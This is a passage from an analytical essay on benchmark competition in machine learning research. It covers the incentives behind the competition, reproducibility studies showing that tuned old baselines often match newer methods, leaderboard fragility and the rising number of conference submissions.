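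Some researchers can work in industry without leaving academia. Abdalla and Abdalla note that the faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry, has included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. A company can pay such researchers for the recognition they earn in their academic posts.

### Profit, pay and status

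Much of this dispute comes from using "profit" for things that aren't profit. Profit goes to owners, such as Google's shareholders, and nobody at Stanford receives it. A student who takes a job at Google earns a salary, as she would at a government laboratory or a company that had never made a profit. A tenured professor who doesn't intend to leave and won't earn more for a top score may still want one for the status.

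Profit, prize money and prestige can be separate motives in a single contest. Netflix offered a million dollars for better recommendations because it wanted to increase its profits. Only one team could win the money, but anyone who did well could enjoy seeing their name on the leaderboard. DARPA's speech contest offered money for research that would earn DARPA no profit.

The distinction affects the remedy. Public ownership of AI companies would remove the profit but leave highly paid jobs for people to compete over. Equal salaries would remove that incentive too, but the professor would still care about leaderboard rankings.

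In the two-lab example, rushing paid if half the 6-point gap between first and second place was more than its cost, *c*. Now split the gap into *G*ₛ, the part that people want for its own sake, and *G*ₘ, the money that the recognition will eventually bring:

$$\frac{G_s + G_m}{2} > c$$

Without the money, the labs would still rush as long as *G*ₛ/2 was more than *c*. If *c* is 1, more than 2 of the 6 points must come from status. The race would therefore continue without the money even if money had supplied 60% of the motive, but it would end if status supplied only 1.5 points.

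Both sides can accept every percentage in the surveys and still disagree, because nobody has measured *G*ₛ. It may not even be fixed. People may admire a top score partly because they know employers value it, and if so, removing the money would also remove some of the status.

### Is convertible status still status?

Someone who blames coordination failure can grant that academics exchange recognition for money and still give the same explanation. A company with ten posts hires the ten applicants it ranks highest, so being good isn't enough. The student would have the same reason to rush if the ten posts were at a charity. She cuts corners because her reward depends on her rank and because nobody can see how long she spent on the baseline.

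Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis give this side some help. They write that a researcher who opts out of the competition for top scores harms her own publications, citations and job prospects, and that a department which opts out risks irrelevance. That is very close to a definition of a coordination failure. Yet they go on to say that reform needs no organised collective action, only a modest change in how individuals read, write and review. If opting out is as costly as they say, they are asking volunteers to take the loss. (Reviewers are the exception. A reviewer who stops demanding a top score loses nothing by it, and if enough of them did so, the authors' incentives would change.)

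The best answer from the political-economy side is that somebody decided how big the gap between first and second should be. The 10 and the 4 are fixed in the two-lab table, but in practice DARPA promised the grant to the winner, and companies made being at the top of the field worth more by competing for the best-known researchers. A funder could have shrunk the gap by giving equal grants to the best five laboratories, without the laboratories having to agree on anything. This argument doesn't require academics to be greedy. But it implies that a government agency can cause a race as easily as a company can, so it is about whoever controls the money and only sometimes about capitalism.

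Critics who blame profit in particular would have to show that carelessness increases with the prospect of company money. Researchers with good prospects in industry should cut more corners than colleagues in the same department who have none, and the habit should have become more common as industry recruited more heavily. Those who blame prestige would have to find people who cut corners to beat a rival when winning brings them little except recognition. They could look at tenured professors who don't want to leave, or at academic fields before the commercial boom, but not at today's doctoral students, because most of them will go to work for companies.

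## The view that benchmark competition drives real progress

People who defend benchmark competition agree that researchers compete hard for top scores, but doubt that this amounts to much of a race. They think the competition has produced much of the field's progress, and that weak papers do little harm because other researchers can check them quickly and move on.

Suppose the student with the bird photographs puts her program online with her paper. Another student downloads it the same evening, removes her new component and runs it again. If the score stays the same, he forgets about the component. If the score drops, he keeps the component, adds an idea of his own and posts a higher score a month later. On this view, it hardly matters that she neglected the baseline, because another student found out in one evening whether her component helped.

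### Shared data, shared code and a contest

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for research in which people share their data and code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a public leaderboard. Where all three practices are routine, a researcher can repeat another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

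Donoho explains what goes wrong when shared data, shared code or a common task is missing. Teams in the Netflix contest mostly kept their code to themselves, so others couldn't build on it. In clinical research, patient records are often private, so outsiders can't try a new method on the same data. Without a common task, researchers who share data and code can still repeat each other's work, but they have no single number to improve, and fewer of them take an interest. Donoho says he accepted the need for a contest against his own inclinations.

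Under the older standard, an author described a method in a paper and shared some of the code. Anyone who tried to rebuild the method ran into steps the author hadn't written down, and often couldn't tell whether the method was bad or they had misunderstood it. Experienced researchers learned to distrust results from other laboratories.

Donoho compares a field that has all three habits to a financial exchange, except that it runs on "intellectual engagement, not money" and produces a shared judgement of which methods work instead of a price. Like those who blame status, he therefore believes academics will compete intensely without being paid for each win, but he thinks the results are good.

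He also thinks deep learning was replaceable. If a different method had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, he argues, companies would have invested heavily in it instead, and thousands of researchers would have improved it as they did deep learning. In earlier decades, contests in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech had led to large gains with older methods.

That argument makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came from the contests. By Donoho's own rough estimate, the world had 10,000 times more computing power in 2023 than at the start of the smartphone era, and companies had spent billions on salaries. Separating these causes would require a field with the same habits but the computers of 2007. The closest example is CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that has run since 1994. Its entrants improved gradually for years without a corporate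 publicity budget. Then Google's AI laboratory DeepMind entered and won, with what Donoho calls overwhelming computational resources.

### What the contests did for researchers

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied DARPA's shared tests for decades and calls them "common tasks". In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), he credits them with three decades of steady improvement in translation and speech recognition.

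In the abstract for his 2011 talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman says DARPA began the contests to protect itself against fraud, but they turned out to be more useful for helping researchers communicate. A newcomer no longer had to collect thousands of recordings before trying an idea, and could compare the result directly with everyone else's. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 to supply such data because limited access to it was holding back the field, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022). In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018) says common tasks also created research communities that crossed institutions and countries.

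According to Donoho, Liberman also noticed how absorbed people became in the early leaderboards. Participants would change something, submit new answers, check the score and start again. Church similarly recalls colleagues testing themselves hourly. Liberman thinks the contests released energy that researchers had never had an outlet for, though a critic might see the repeated submissions as effort without progress.

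Common tasks also made some shortcuts harder to take. A laboratory that enters a contest can't choose its own test the way Bledsoe and Browning did. It can still neglect the baseline, because the organisers score only the answers it submits.

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist and critic of peer review, gives the bluntest defence of this view. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), he praises machine learning for being honest about the "ruthless competition" that drives researchers. He argues that the field has no foundation beyond evaluation. Nobody can prove that a program will work on new examples, so researchers show that it works on some and share the data and code to convince their colleagues. He says a paper claiming that something can't be predicted is useless, because a high school student will change the rules slightly and predict it.

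Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, compares the process to distributed optimization, in which many computers work on parts of a problem and share their results. If research groups are like those computers, one group can take a bad step without ruining the search, as long as others notice and go a different way. Recht complains that people in the field would rather invent more statistical tests than find out why the process works so well.

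In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht also jokes that the author of a successful paper goes on to make billions of dollars in a startup. People who blame profit could quote this joke.

### Hardt's puzzle

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that climbing leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who believes the advances are real has to accept that benchmarks worked. He also agrees with nearly everything the critics of benchmarks say, writing that "all of this is true" about charges that include narrow research goals, gaming, social bias and the exploitation of the people who label the data.

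By textbook standards, gains on benchmarks should not have carried over to new data. Statisticians advised researchers to keep test data locked away, but researchers published it online. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, and each paper may rest on many unreported runs. This repeated testing could easily have inflated the top programs' scores.

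Hardt answers that a benchmark's scores are unreliable but its rankings are much more reliable. When researchers tested the same programs on new data, the scores changed but the programs mostly kept their order. Suppose the bird student's program falls from 93.4% to 85% on new photographs and an older one falls from 90% to 81%. Both published scores were far too high, but anyone who used them to choose a program still chose the better one. This would also explain why researchers could test designs on CIFAR-10 with little compute and then build larger versions of the promising ones for ImageNet.

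If only the ranking matters, some apparent carelessness may be harmless. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when the people labelling test data make mistakes, it is best for benchmarking to collect just one label per example. Organisers who do this are spending their money well, though an outsider might accuse them of cutting corners.

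The argument gives weaker support to the bird student's actual result, which was only 0.3 percentage points above the previous best. On 5,000 photographs, a score of 93.4% has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so a new set of photographs could easily reverse the order. Even a stable ranking compares whole programs and doesn't show which part made one better. Hers may be better than the standard network because she spent two months tuning it, while her new component contributes nothing. In that case, the improvement would be real but her paper would explain it incorrectly.

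Hardt thinks benchmarks now face a crisis. Companies train language models on much of the internet, so one model's training data may include more material resembling the test than another's. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

Combining many tests into one ranking causes a different problem, because the order of two models can depend on which other models enter. Suppose model A comes first on two tests and second on a third, while model B comes second on the first two and first on the third. If organisers add up the places, A wins with 4 to B's 5. Then two weaker models enter. They trail both A and B on the first two tests but beat A, but not B, on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B wins.

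Recht doubts that any leaderboard can settle which generative AI is best, because people judge these systems as consumer products. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight now serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. Hardt's defence is therefore strongest for the 2010s, when researchers trained their programs on the same images and compared them on a single task.

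### Ten scientists and two approaches

Some philosophers defend competition for credit in science generally. In a 2003 paper, Michael Strevens discusses the "priority rule", which rewards only whoever comes first. He explains this apparently unfair rule as a way of dividing scientists among projects.

Suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem and know of two approaches, A and B. Only one can work, and there is a 70% chance that it is A and a 30% chance that it is B. If *n* scientists work on the right approach, the chance that one of them succeeds is *n*/(*n* + 1), so one scientist has a 50% chance and nine together have a 90% chance. The first to succeed gets all the credit, and everyone on the same approach is equally likely to be first.

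| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance of credit for each scientist on A | Chance of credit for each scientist on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 63.6% | 6.4% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 78.0% | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 82.2% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 83.8% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 84.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

If all ten scientists choose A, the approach more likely to be right, the problem goes unsolved more than a third of the time. But a scientist who wants credit will move to B, because that raises her chance of getting it from 6.4% to 15%. A second will follow, because 10% is better than 7%. A third will stay on A, because moving would lower his chance from 7.8% to 7.5%. Eight end up on A and two on B, which is nearly as good as the best possible split, although none of them was trying to help the group.

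Kitcher similarly concluded that scientists who want glory can do better as a group than scientists who each want only the truth. The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* raises the worry that people who want glory might publish fraudulent results. Its author finds little in Kitcher's paper to answer this, beyond the remark that vices, even fraud, may play a constructive role.

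The scientists in the example know the odds and what their colleagues have chosen, which real scientists often don't. On his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg says that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models can't support the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour.

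Also, scientists in the example can choose what to work on but not how carefully to work. If all eight scientists on A skipped their checks to beat each other, the table would look the same.

Machine learning researchers may have less reason than the scientists in the table to leave a crowded approach. Those scientists move to B because every extra colleague on A makes them less likely to get credit. But if conferences accept any small improvement to a popular method, nearly everyone on A can get credit. This would likely lead to what Koch and Peterson call an "epistemic monoculture". Shared code can make the crowding worse. Donoho thinks researchers favour deep learning partly because its code is more polished and convenient, and neglect methods based on decision trees, which may make more sense for data in ordinary tables.

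### If the competition works, is it still a race?

Defenders of benchmark competition concede many of its faults. Donoho says the early challenges were radically narrow in focus, and describes papers in the field as "highly stereotyped press releases" for data and code. He says a set of random tweaks can win a close contest by luck, without anyone necessarily learning anything. He also complains that researchers get little recognition for matching the best score with far less computing. He answers that a community which shares its work will recognise the important advances and spread them, so it can tolerate many forgettable papers.

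He therefore disagrees with both earlier views. People who blame Moloch and people who blame capitalism agree that researchers have sacrificed something valuable, but argue about why. If the field loses one evening because of a skipped check, neither side has much to explain.

But a field can make progress while its members race. In the two-lab table, both labs rushed and got 6 each instead of 7. Even if their readers gained more from seeing the results early than they lost from the mistakes, the labs would still have raced and ended up worse off. Customers can benefit in the same way when two shops keep undercutting each other. Such a race wouldn't be a case of Moloch, though, because the outcome wouldn't be worse for everyone.

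The defence also depends on people doing the quick checks. The second student can find out in an evening that the bird component does nothing, but he probably won't get a paper out of it. If he only wants a higher score, he can leave the component in and add his own. After a few years of this, the best program might have an excellent score and still contain a dozen components that nobody has tested separately.

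Progress through benchmark competition also depends on people sharing their code. Donoho complains that the big companies, apart from Meta, often keep their data and models to themselves, though in 2023 he expected their advantage to be temporary. Some of DARPA's contests also let entrants keep their methods secret, so a public sponsor can make the same mistake. But a company has a reason to hide a method that makes money, while an academic has to show a method to somebody to get credit for it. A race for credit could therefore do less harm than a race for profit, even if the competitors were just as desperate to win.

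## Do benchmark gains hold up when others check them?

Defenders of benchmark competition assume that a weak result does the field little harm because somebody soon checks it. Between 2017 and 2020, several teams checked whole areas of machine learning and mostly found that new methods did little or no better than carefully tuned old ones. Other researchers rebuilt some of the field's most heavily used test sets and found that the programs that scored better on the original tests also scored better on the new ones.

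### Five ways to get a better score

Suppose the student's new component for recognising birds does nothing. She can still get a bold number in the results table in five ways, and she may not notice that she is using them.

A researcher can make her program look better by leaving the baseline untuned. A good choice of settings, such as how fast a program learns, can matter more than its design. If she tries 200 settings for her own program and one for the standard network, she is mostly measuring the effect of the extra tuning.

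She can report the best of several runs. Training starts from random numbers, which depend on a "seed", so two runs of the same program give slightly different scores. If her scores typically stray 0.2 points from their average, the best of ten runs will score about 0.3 points above it, or fifteen photographs, which was her whole margin over the previous best.

She can tune on the test set, choosing among her forty versions by their test scores instead of their validation scores. How much luck can this add? Suppose 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each takes a test of 10,000 photographs. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the truth, is

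$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 points. The highest of 100 independent results lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average. The luckiest method will therefore score about 90.75%, and its inventor can report a gain of 0.75 points over a typical rival that is just as good.

In practice the gain from luck is smaller, because all the methods are tested on the same photographs and tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose every method gets 8,800 easy photographs right and 800 hard ones wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 400. The average score is still 90%, but the methods' scores can differ only on those 400 photographs. The typical deviation falls to ten photographs, or 0.1 points, and the luckiest of 100 methods beats the average by only 0.25 points. In general, if the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ, the lead from luck is multiplied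 by √(1 − ρ). In this example ρ is 0.89.

Researchers can make a method look better by leaving out the datasets on which it lost. A method no better than its rival will still win on about five datasets out of ten, and a table of only those five would show it winning every time. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of benchmark papers from four leading conferences and found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. With so few datasets reported, losses would have been easy to omit, though this doesn't prove that anyone omitted them.

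Finally, test examples can leak into the training data, so that a program scores well by remembering them. In CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images in 100 categories, 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set. Liao and colleagues report that scores fell by up to 14% in relative terms once researchers removed the duplicates. The people who compiled the collection made this mistake, and it inflated the scores of everyone who used it.

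### Old methods, properly tuned

Recommender systems pick films, songs or articles that a user might like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for these systems. They asked the authors for any missing code or data and waited 30 days, but could reproduce the results of only seven.

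They ran these seven networks with the settings their inventors had reported, and compared them with simple methods that they tuned themselves. One simple method finds users with similar tastes and recommends what they liked. Six of the seven networks often lost to the simple methods. The seventh beat them by 10 to 20%, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method from 2011.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that on one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody beat every other method by a large margin. The code for two of the networks showed that their developers had decided how long to train by looking at the test results. Another network, SpectralCF, easily beat all the simple methods on the test data its developers had shared, but that data contained far more popular films than a random split would have produced. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split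 the data at random, as the original paper described, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular films. They asked its developers about this and got no explanation.

The researchers tuned the simple methods afresh but kept the networks' existing settings. This may have favored the simple methods, although the networks' inventors had every reason to find good settings on those same datasets. In a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) reported that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 networks whose results they could reproduce.

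Recommender researchers often used different datasets, which makes their results hard to compare. Metric learning researchers shared the same few datasets but still made mistakes. They train networks to place pictures of the same thing close together, so that a search with one picture of a sparrow finds other sparrows. Their papers often reported that new methods were more than twice as accurate as decade-old ones.

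In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained 14 methods on the same network with the same image processing. They tuned each method through 50 rounds of search without using the test images, then trained it ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour showed the same species, car model or product.

| Test images | Contrastive loss, from 2006 | Best of the other 13 methods |
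|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% (published 2019) |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% (published 2018) |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% (published 2019) |

On the bird benchmark, the oldest method scored highest. The gains on the car and product benchmarks are larger than the margin of error, so thirteen years of research did produce some improvement, but far less than a doubling.

Musgrave and colleagues traced part of the exaggeration to a 2016 paper whose authors tested the two classic methods with code that used only a tiny fraction of the information in each batch of images. Later researchers mostly copied the low scores into their own tables instead of running the old methods again. Some also started from a better network than their rivals had. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network that scored 48.7% on the bird photographs before any training on them, and compared its results with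 those of rival methods built on a network that started at 41.1%. Most authors also had no validation set. They checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest.

A language model predicts the next word or character of a text. Researchers measure its errors by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The usual baseline was the LSTM, a network design from 1997. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic search to tune the LSTM and two newer designs. On a standard collection of newspaper text, the newer designs had published perplexities of 65.4 and 64.0. With equal tuning and at a similar size, they reached 62.2 and 59.7, while the LSTM reached 58.3. The LSTM also did best on a second collection, and all three were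 nearly level on a third.

Melis and colleagues also retrained the tuned programs with new seeds. The results varied by 0.4 to 0.5, so the researchers suggest trusting only a gap of about 1.0 or more. Tuning improved one newer design much less than it improved the LSTM. They suspect that its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they call "nearly unavoidable" when developing a model. An unfair baseline can therefore result from ordinary work on one's own idea, even without competition.

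*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven designs for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Given enough tuning and restarts, most designs reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the 2014 paper that introduced GANs. The best-scoring design could depend on how much computing a researcher used for tuning. The scores were also flawed, because a program that merely stored its training images would have got a perfect one.

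Repeating these image experiments would keep one graphics processor busy for almost seven years. The second student in the last section could find out in an evening whether removing the bird component changed the score, but a fair comparison, in which every method gets the same tuning, takes far more computing time. Lucic and colleagues all worked at Google, and Melis and colleagues at its laboratory DeepMind, where computing time was easier to get. Melis and colleagues also set a new state of the art on two datasets while doing their check, and few people who check other researchers' work can count on that.

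Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that examined evaluation in particular areas, and found the same failures in one area after another. In text search, a method from 2004 without a neural network still beat every neural method published up to 2019. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, a slightly modified random search beat many neural methods on simulated control tasks. The review can't establish how common such failures are, because people tend to check the areas they already distrust. (Researchers had made similar complaints before the commercial boom.)

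### Explanations that went further than the experiments

A researcher can report a score honestly and still exaggerate what it means. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes four habits of this kind.

Authors present guesses as explanations. Batch normalization is a widely used technique that makes networks easier to train. The paper that introduced it attributed the benefit to reducing "internal covariate shift", a change in the numbers passing between a network's layers, but never defined precisely how to measure that change. Later authors repeated the explanation as a well-known fact, although other research suggests it may be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt prefer how the inventors of dropout, another technique, put a speculative comparison with sexual reproduction in a separate section on their motivation.

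Authors also fail to find out where a gain came from. They change several things at once and skip the ablation, an experiment that removes the changes one at a time. Readers then assume that every change helped. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that someone who proposes five improvements without testing each one seems to have done more work than someone who proposes one, even though they have done too little.

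Many papers include mathematics mainly to impress. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations because reviewers liked them. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular training procedure that works well in practice, included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than those people mostly use Adam for. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong.

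The last habit is using terms that overstate results. "Reading comprehension" has come to mean accurate answers on particular datasets. One paper reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer, but its program had sorted test photographs much like those it had trained on, while a dermatologist has to deal with whatever condition a patient has.

Lipton and Steinhardt criticize their own papers too. They took their other examples mostly from established researchers, because students would find it harder to respond. They also say that standards of reproducibility had improved greatly over the previous decade. Their examples show what overclaiming looks like, but they did not count how often it occurs, and they only suspect that such habits were becoming more common.

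Their guesses about the causes give some support to both sides of the wider dispute. Citation counts and attention fit a race for status, but "entrepreneurial opportunity" is about money. Adding a theorem nobody needs takes extra work, so at least one of the habits doesn't fit the picture of researchers rushing. It looks more like Robert Frank's arms race, in which everyone puts work into decoration and nobody ends up more impressive than anyone else.

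### Test sets that survived heavy use

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures for collecting photographs as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. If repeated testing on the same images does as much damage as textbooks warn, scores on the original test sets should have been close to worthless by then.

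The programs scored lower on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed largely the same. This suggests that the scores fell mostly because the new photographs were harder, rather than because researchers had fitted their programs to the quirks of the old test photographs. If fitting were the main cause, the newest programs should have lost the most and dropped in the ranking, because their designers had learned from years of earlier test scores.

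Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same problem in Kaggle's contests. Kaggle ranks entrants on one secret test set during a contest and picks the winner on another, so entrants who had merely fitted the first should have dropped sharply at the end. Liao and colleagues reviewed this line of research and concluded that a decade of reuse caused "little-to-no overfitting" on several popular benchmarks, including ImageNet, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 Kaggle contests. They add that most of the evidence comes from classification, and that overfitting may be worse on benchmarks where programs predict a quantity, such as a price.

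Arithmetic helps to explain this result. In the example of independent methods at 90% accuracy, going from 100 methods to 10,000 raises the luckiest lead only from 0.75 to about 1.2 points. Shared errors make it smaller still. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 26 points between 2010 and 2017, and luck could not have supplied much of that. (Someone who combined the feedback from thousands of submissions to work out the answers could gain far more, but that is closer to cheating than to ordinary research.)

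Melis and colleagues found something similar in language modelling. Their automatic search ran thousands of trials, so it had many chances to pick a lucky result. But the results it picked were only about one standard deviation better than the average from retraining the same programs.

### How both findings can be true

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) ranks the claims a researcher can make about a method in a "claim ladder". The lowest claim is the score. The next claims, in ascending order, are that the method beat named rivals under equal conditions, that the new idea caused the gain, that the gain survives on other data, and that it helps with the real task. Each claim needs new evidence, and a leaderboard normally supports no claim above the comparison with rivals.

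Recht and colleagues tested finished programs, including whatever tuning and tricks they contained. Musgrave and colleagues tested the ideas separately, by training a model with each one under the same conditions. The bird student's program could therefore keep its lead on new photographs even if that lead came entirely from her tuning.

In 2018, researchers raised the ImageNet accuracy of an older network, ResNet-50, by about four points using a collection of small tricks. It overtook newer and supposedly better designs. The earlier gains from those designs may have been real, but their inventors had compared them with a version of ResNet-50 that these tricks could still improve.

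The size of the gain also matters. AlexNet's ten-point lead would have survived almost any change in the seeds or the tuning budget, but most gains are much smaller. In machine translation, researchers score programs with a measure called BLEU. Liao and colleagues report that unstated choices, such as whether to convert the text to lower case, can change the score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation dataset, the gap between first and second place was 0.14 points.

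The five shortcuts therefore do very different amounts of harm. Test-set reuse, which textbooks warn about most, seems to have done little. Comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one did much more, and made metric learning and recommender systems appear to progress for years.

These findings are awkward for the defenders of benchmark competition. Metric learning had standard datasets and some public code, but researchers still copied the faulty 2016 baselines for about four years before Musgrave and colleagues published their check. Donoho could more easily explain the problems in recommender research by saying that it lacked what he calls frictionless reproducibility. Fewer than half of the programs could be run again, and researchers used over 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers.

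It is harder to say how much more was lost. Some researchers must have spent those years improving methods that had no advantage, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that other authors had used one of the weak networks as a baseline. But if the old methods were just as good, people who used the new ones got equally good results, using somewhat more computation.

### What still holds for language models

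Most of these studies are now dated. Leading language models no longer use LSTMs, and few people would now consider using the image generators that Lucic and colleagues compared. In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, YongKyung Oh (2026) tested whether the top rankings on ten public leaderboards were meaningful at the end of 2025.

Oh took up to 20 of the best models on each leaderboard and compared every pair. The model with the better average counts as the winner, and the comparison counts as fragile if the winner fails any of three tests:

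* The average gap between the two models must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of that gap across tasks.
* The winner must do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
* Its lead must survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

Suppose model A beats model B by 5 points on four school subjects and loses by 2 points on six others. A's average is 0.8 points higher, so a leaderboard ranks it first. The gap of 0.22 standard deviations passes the size test. But A wins only 40% of the subjects, and if the organisers drop two of those, B takes the lead. The comparison is fragile even though nobody has made a mistake or broken a rule.

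On a leaderboard for MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, 39% of comparisons were fragile, compared with 44% on LiveBench, another benchmark for language models, and up to 75% in forecasting. The top two models on the MMLU leaderboard were only 0.08% apart. Comparisons among the top ten, the ones people have in mind when they speak of the state of the art, were the most fragile. Using more of the 57 subjects didn't make comparisons less fragile, because the models' strengths differed from subject to subject.

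These percentages depend on a strict rule, which counts a lead as fragile if it fails any one of three tests. Oh answers that each threshold is lenient, and that the MMLU figure stays above 30% when any one of them varies. But a conventional statistical test found a significant difference in 75% of the MMLU comparisons, so that ranking is far from random. A lead may also be fragile because one model is good at chemistry and the other at law. Oh does not settle how much of the fragility comes from the variety of the tasks and how much from weak evidence.

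Oh's study tested leaderboards rather than the tables in research papers, and many of the language models on those leaderboards come from companies. At major conferences, the share of abstracts that mention "state-of-the-art" often exceeds 30%, but Oh did not check how many of those papers rest on a fragile comparison. The study is therefore better evidence about how little a top leaderboard rank means than about how university researchers behave.

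Rankings have also been more dependable than scores for language models. Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* reports that models kept nearly the same order across 264,761 reworded questions. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical, was above 0.9. But scores fell sharply when benchmark developers replaced a test with a new kind of problem. They dropped from 93.9% to 77.8% between two versions of SWE-bench, a programming test, although the order of the models held, and from 84.6% to 0.37% between two versions of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

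The drop in scores on ARC-AGI did not last. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard version of the same test. A low score on a new test may show that earlier scores exaggerated what models could do, but it predicts little about how the next model will perform.

Paul's stable rankings can be consistent with the research Oh cites, in which small changes to the format of questions moved models by several places. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 still allows nine or ten of those pairs to swap order. If most of the swaps happen near the top, the overall ranking can be very stable even though it's unclear which model is first.

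Leaked data is probably a worse problem for language models, which learn from much of the internet, than it was for CIFAR-100. Oh cites evidence that rewording MMLU questions lowers accuracy substantially. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that traditional evaluation methods are no longer good enough for generative AI, and recommend competitions instead.

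There is less evidence about whether researchers still neglect their baselines. The blog post *Are we all lost in leaderboards, SOTAs in conference papers, and all?* (2026) describes, from one researcher's memory, several papers that credited a new model for gains that came from a better-tuned optimizer, longer training or more computing power. Repeating what Musgrave and colleagues did would require training every competing method ten times, which would be extremely expensive for a large language model.

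Oh's proposed remedy, by contrast, would take authors a few minutes. They would report how many tasks their model won, using results they already have, and write "ranks first on this benchmark" if that is all they can support. Lack of time therefore can't explain why so few do it. Oh argues that publication rewards bold claims, so an author who hedges alone is at a disadvantage to those who don't, and only the conferences can change this, by making everyone hedge. This applies the coordination-failure view to a single phrase in an abstract. The leaderboard data can't test that explanation because they don't show why anyone wrote the phrase.

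## What competition over publication counts has done to papers and reviewing

Researchers can also compete by writing more papers. Machine learning conferences now get so many submissions that some organisers limit how many one person may send.

### How many papers there are

NeurIPS received about 1,700 submissions in 2014 and more than 21,000 in 2025. CVPR received 16,092 in 2026, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). That was 24% more than the year before and over twice as many as five years earlier.

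ICLR's organisers counted 19,525 valid submissions for their 2026 conference. The number for 2027 is less certain. Hiemstra (2026) wrote on Mastodon that there were 60,000, and attached a post by Denny Zhou saying that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined. The table in Zhou's post ends with 55,972 for 2026, which is probably a running total, since the organisers counted 19,525 that year. If so, the two claims are consistent. But the 60,000 figure comes from social media and may include papers that the organisers later excluded.

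Sources give different figures for the number of submissions to ICML 2026. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) cites a study of 24,661 submissions, while *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Recht, 2026) gives "over 33000". The Scientist (2026) reports that the organisers rejected just under 500 papers for breaking one rule, about 2% of the total. That suggests roughly 25,000 submissions, but 500 out of 33,000 is 1.5%, which a journalist might also round to 2%. The higher figure may include entries that authors registered and never finished, but this is a guess.

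The best figures come from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. According to The Insider (2026), arXiv's section for AI papers grew more than sixfold in those last two years.

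### Why it pays to submit more

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. In a larger repeat in 2021, the two committees disagreed on 23%, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the review process again.

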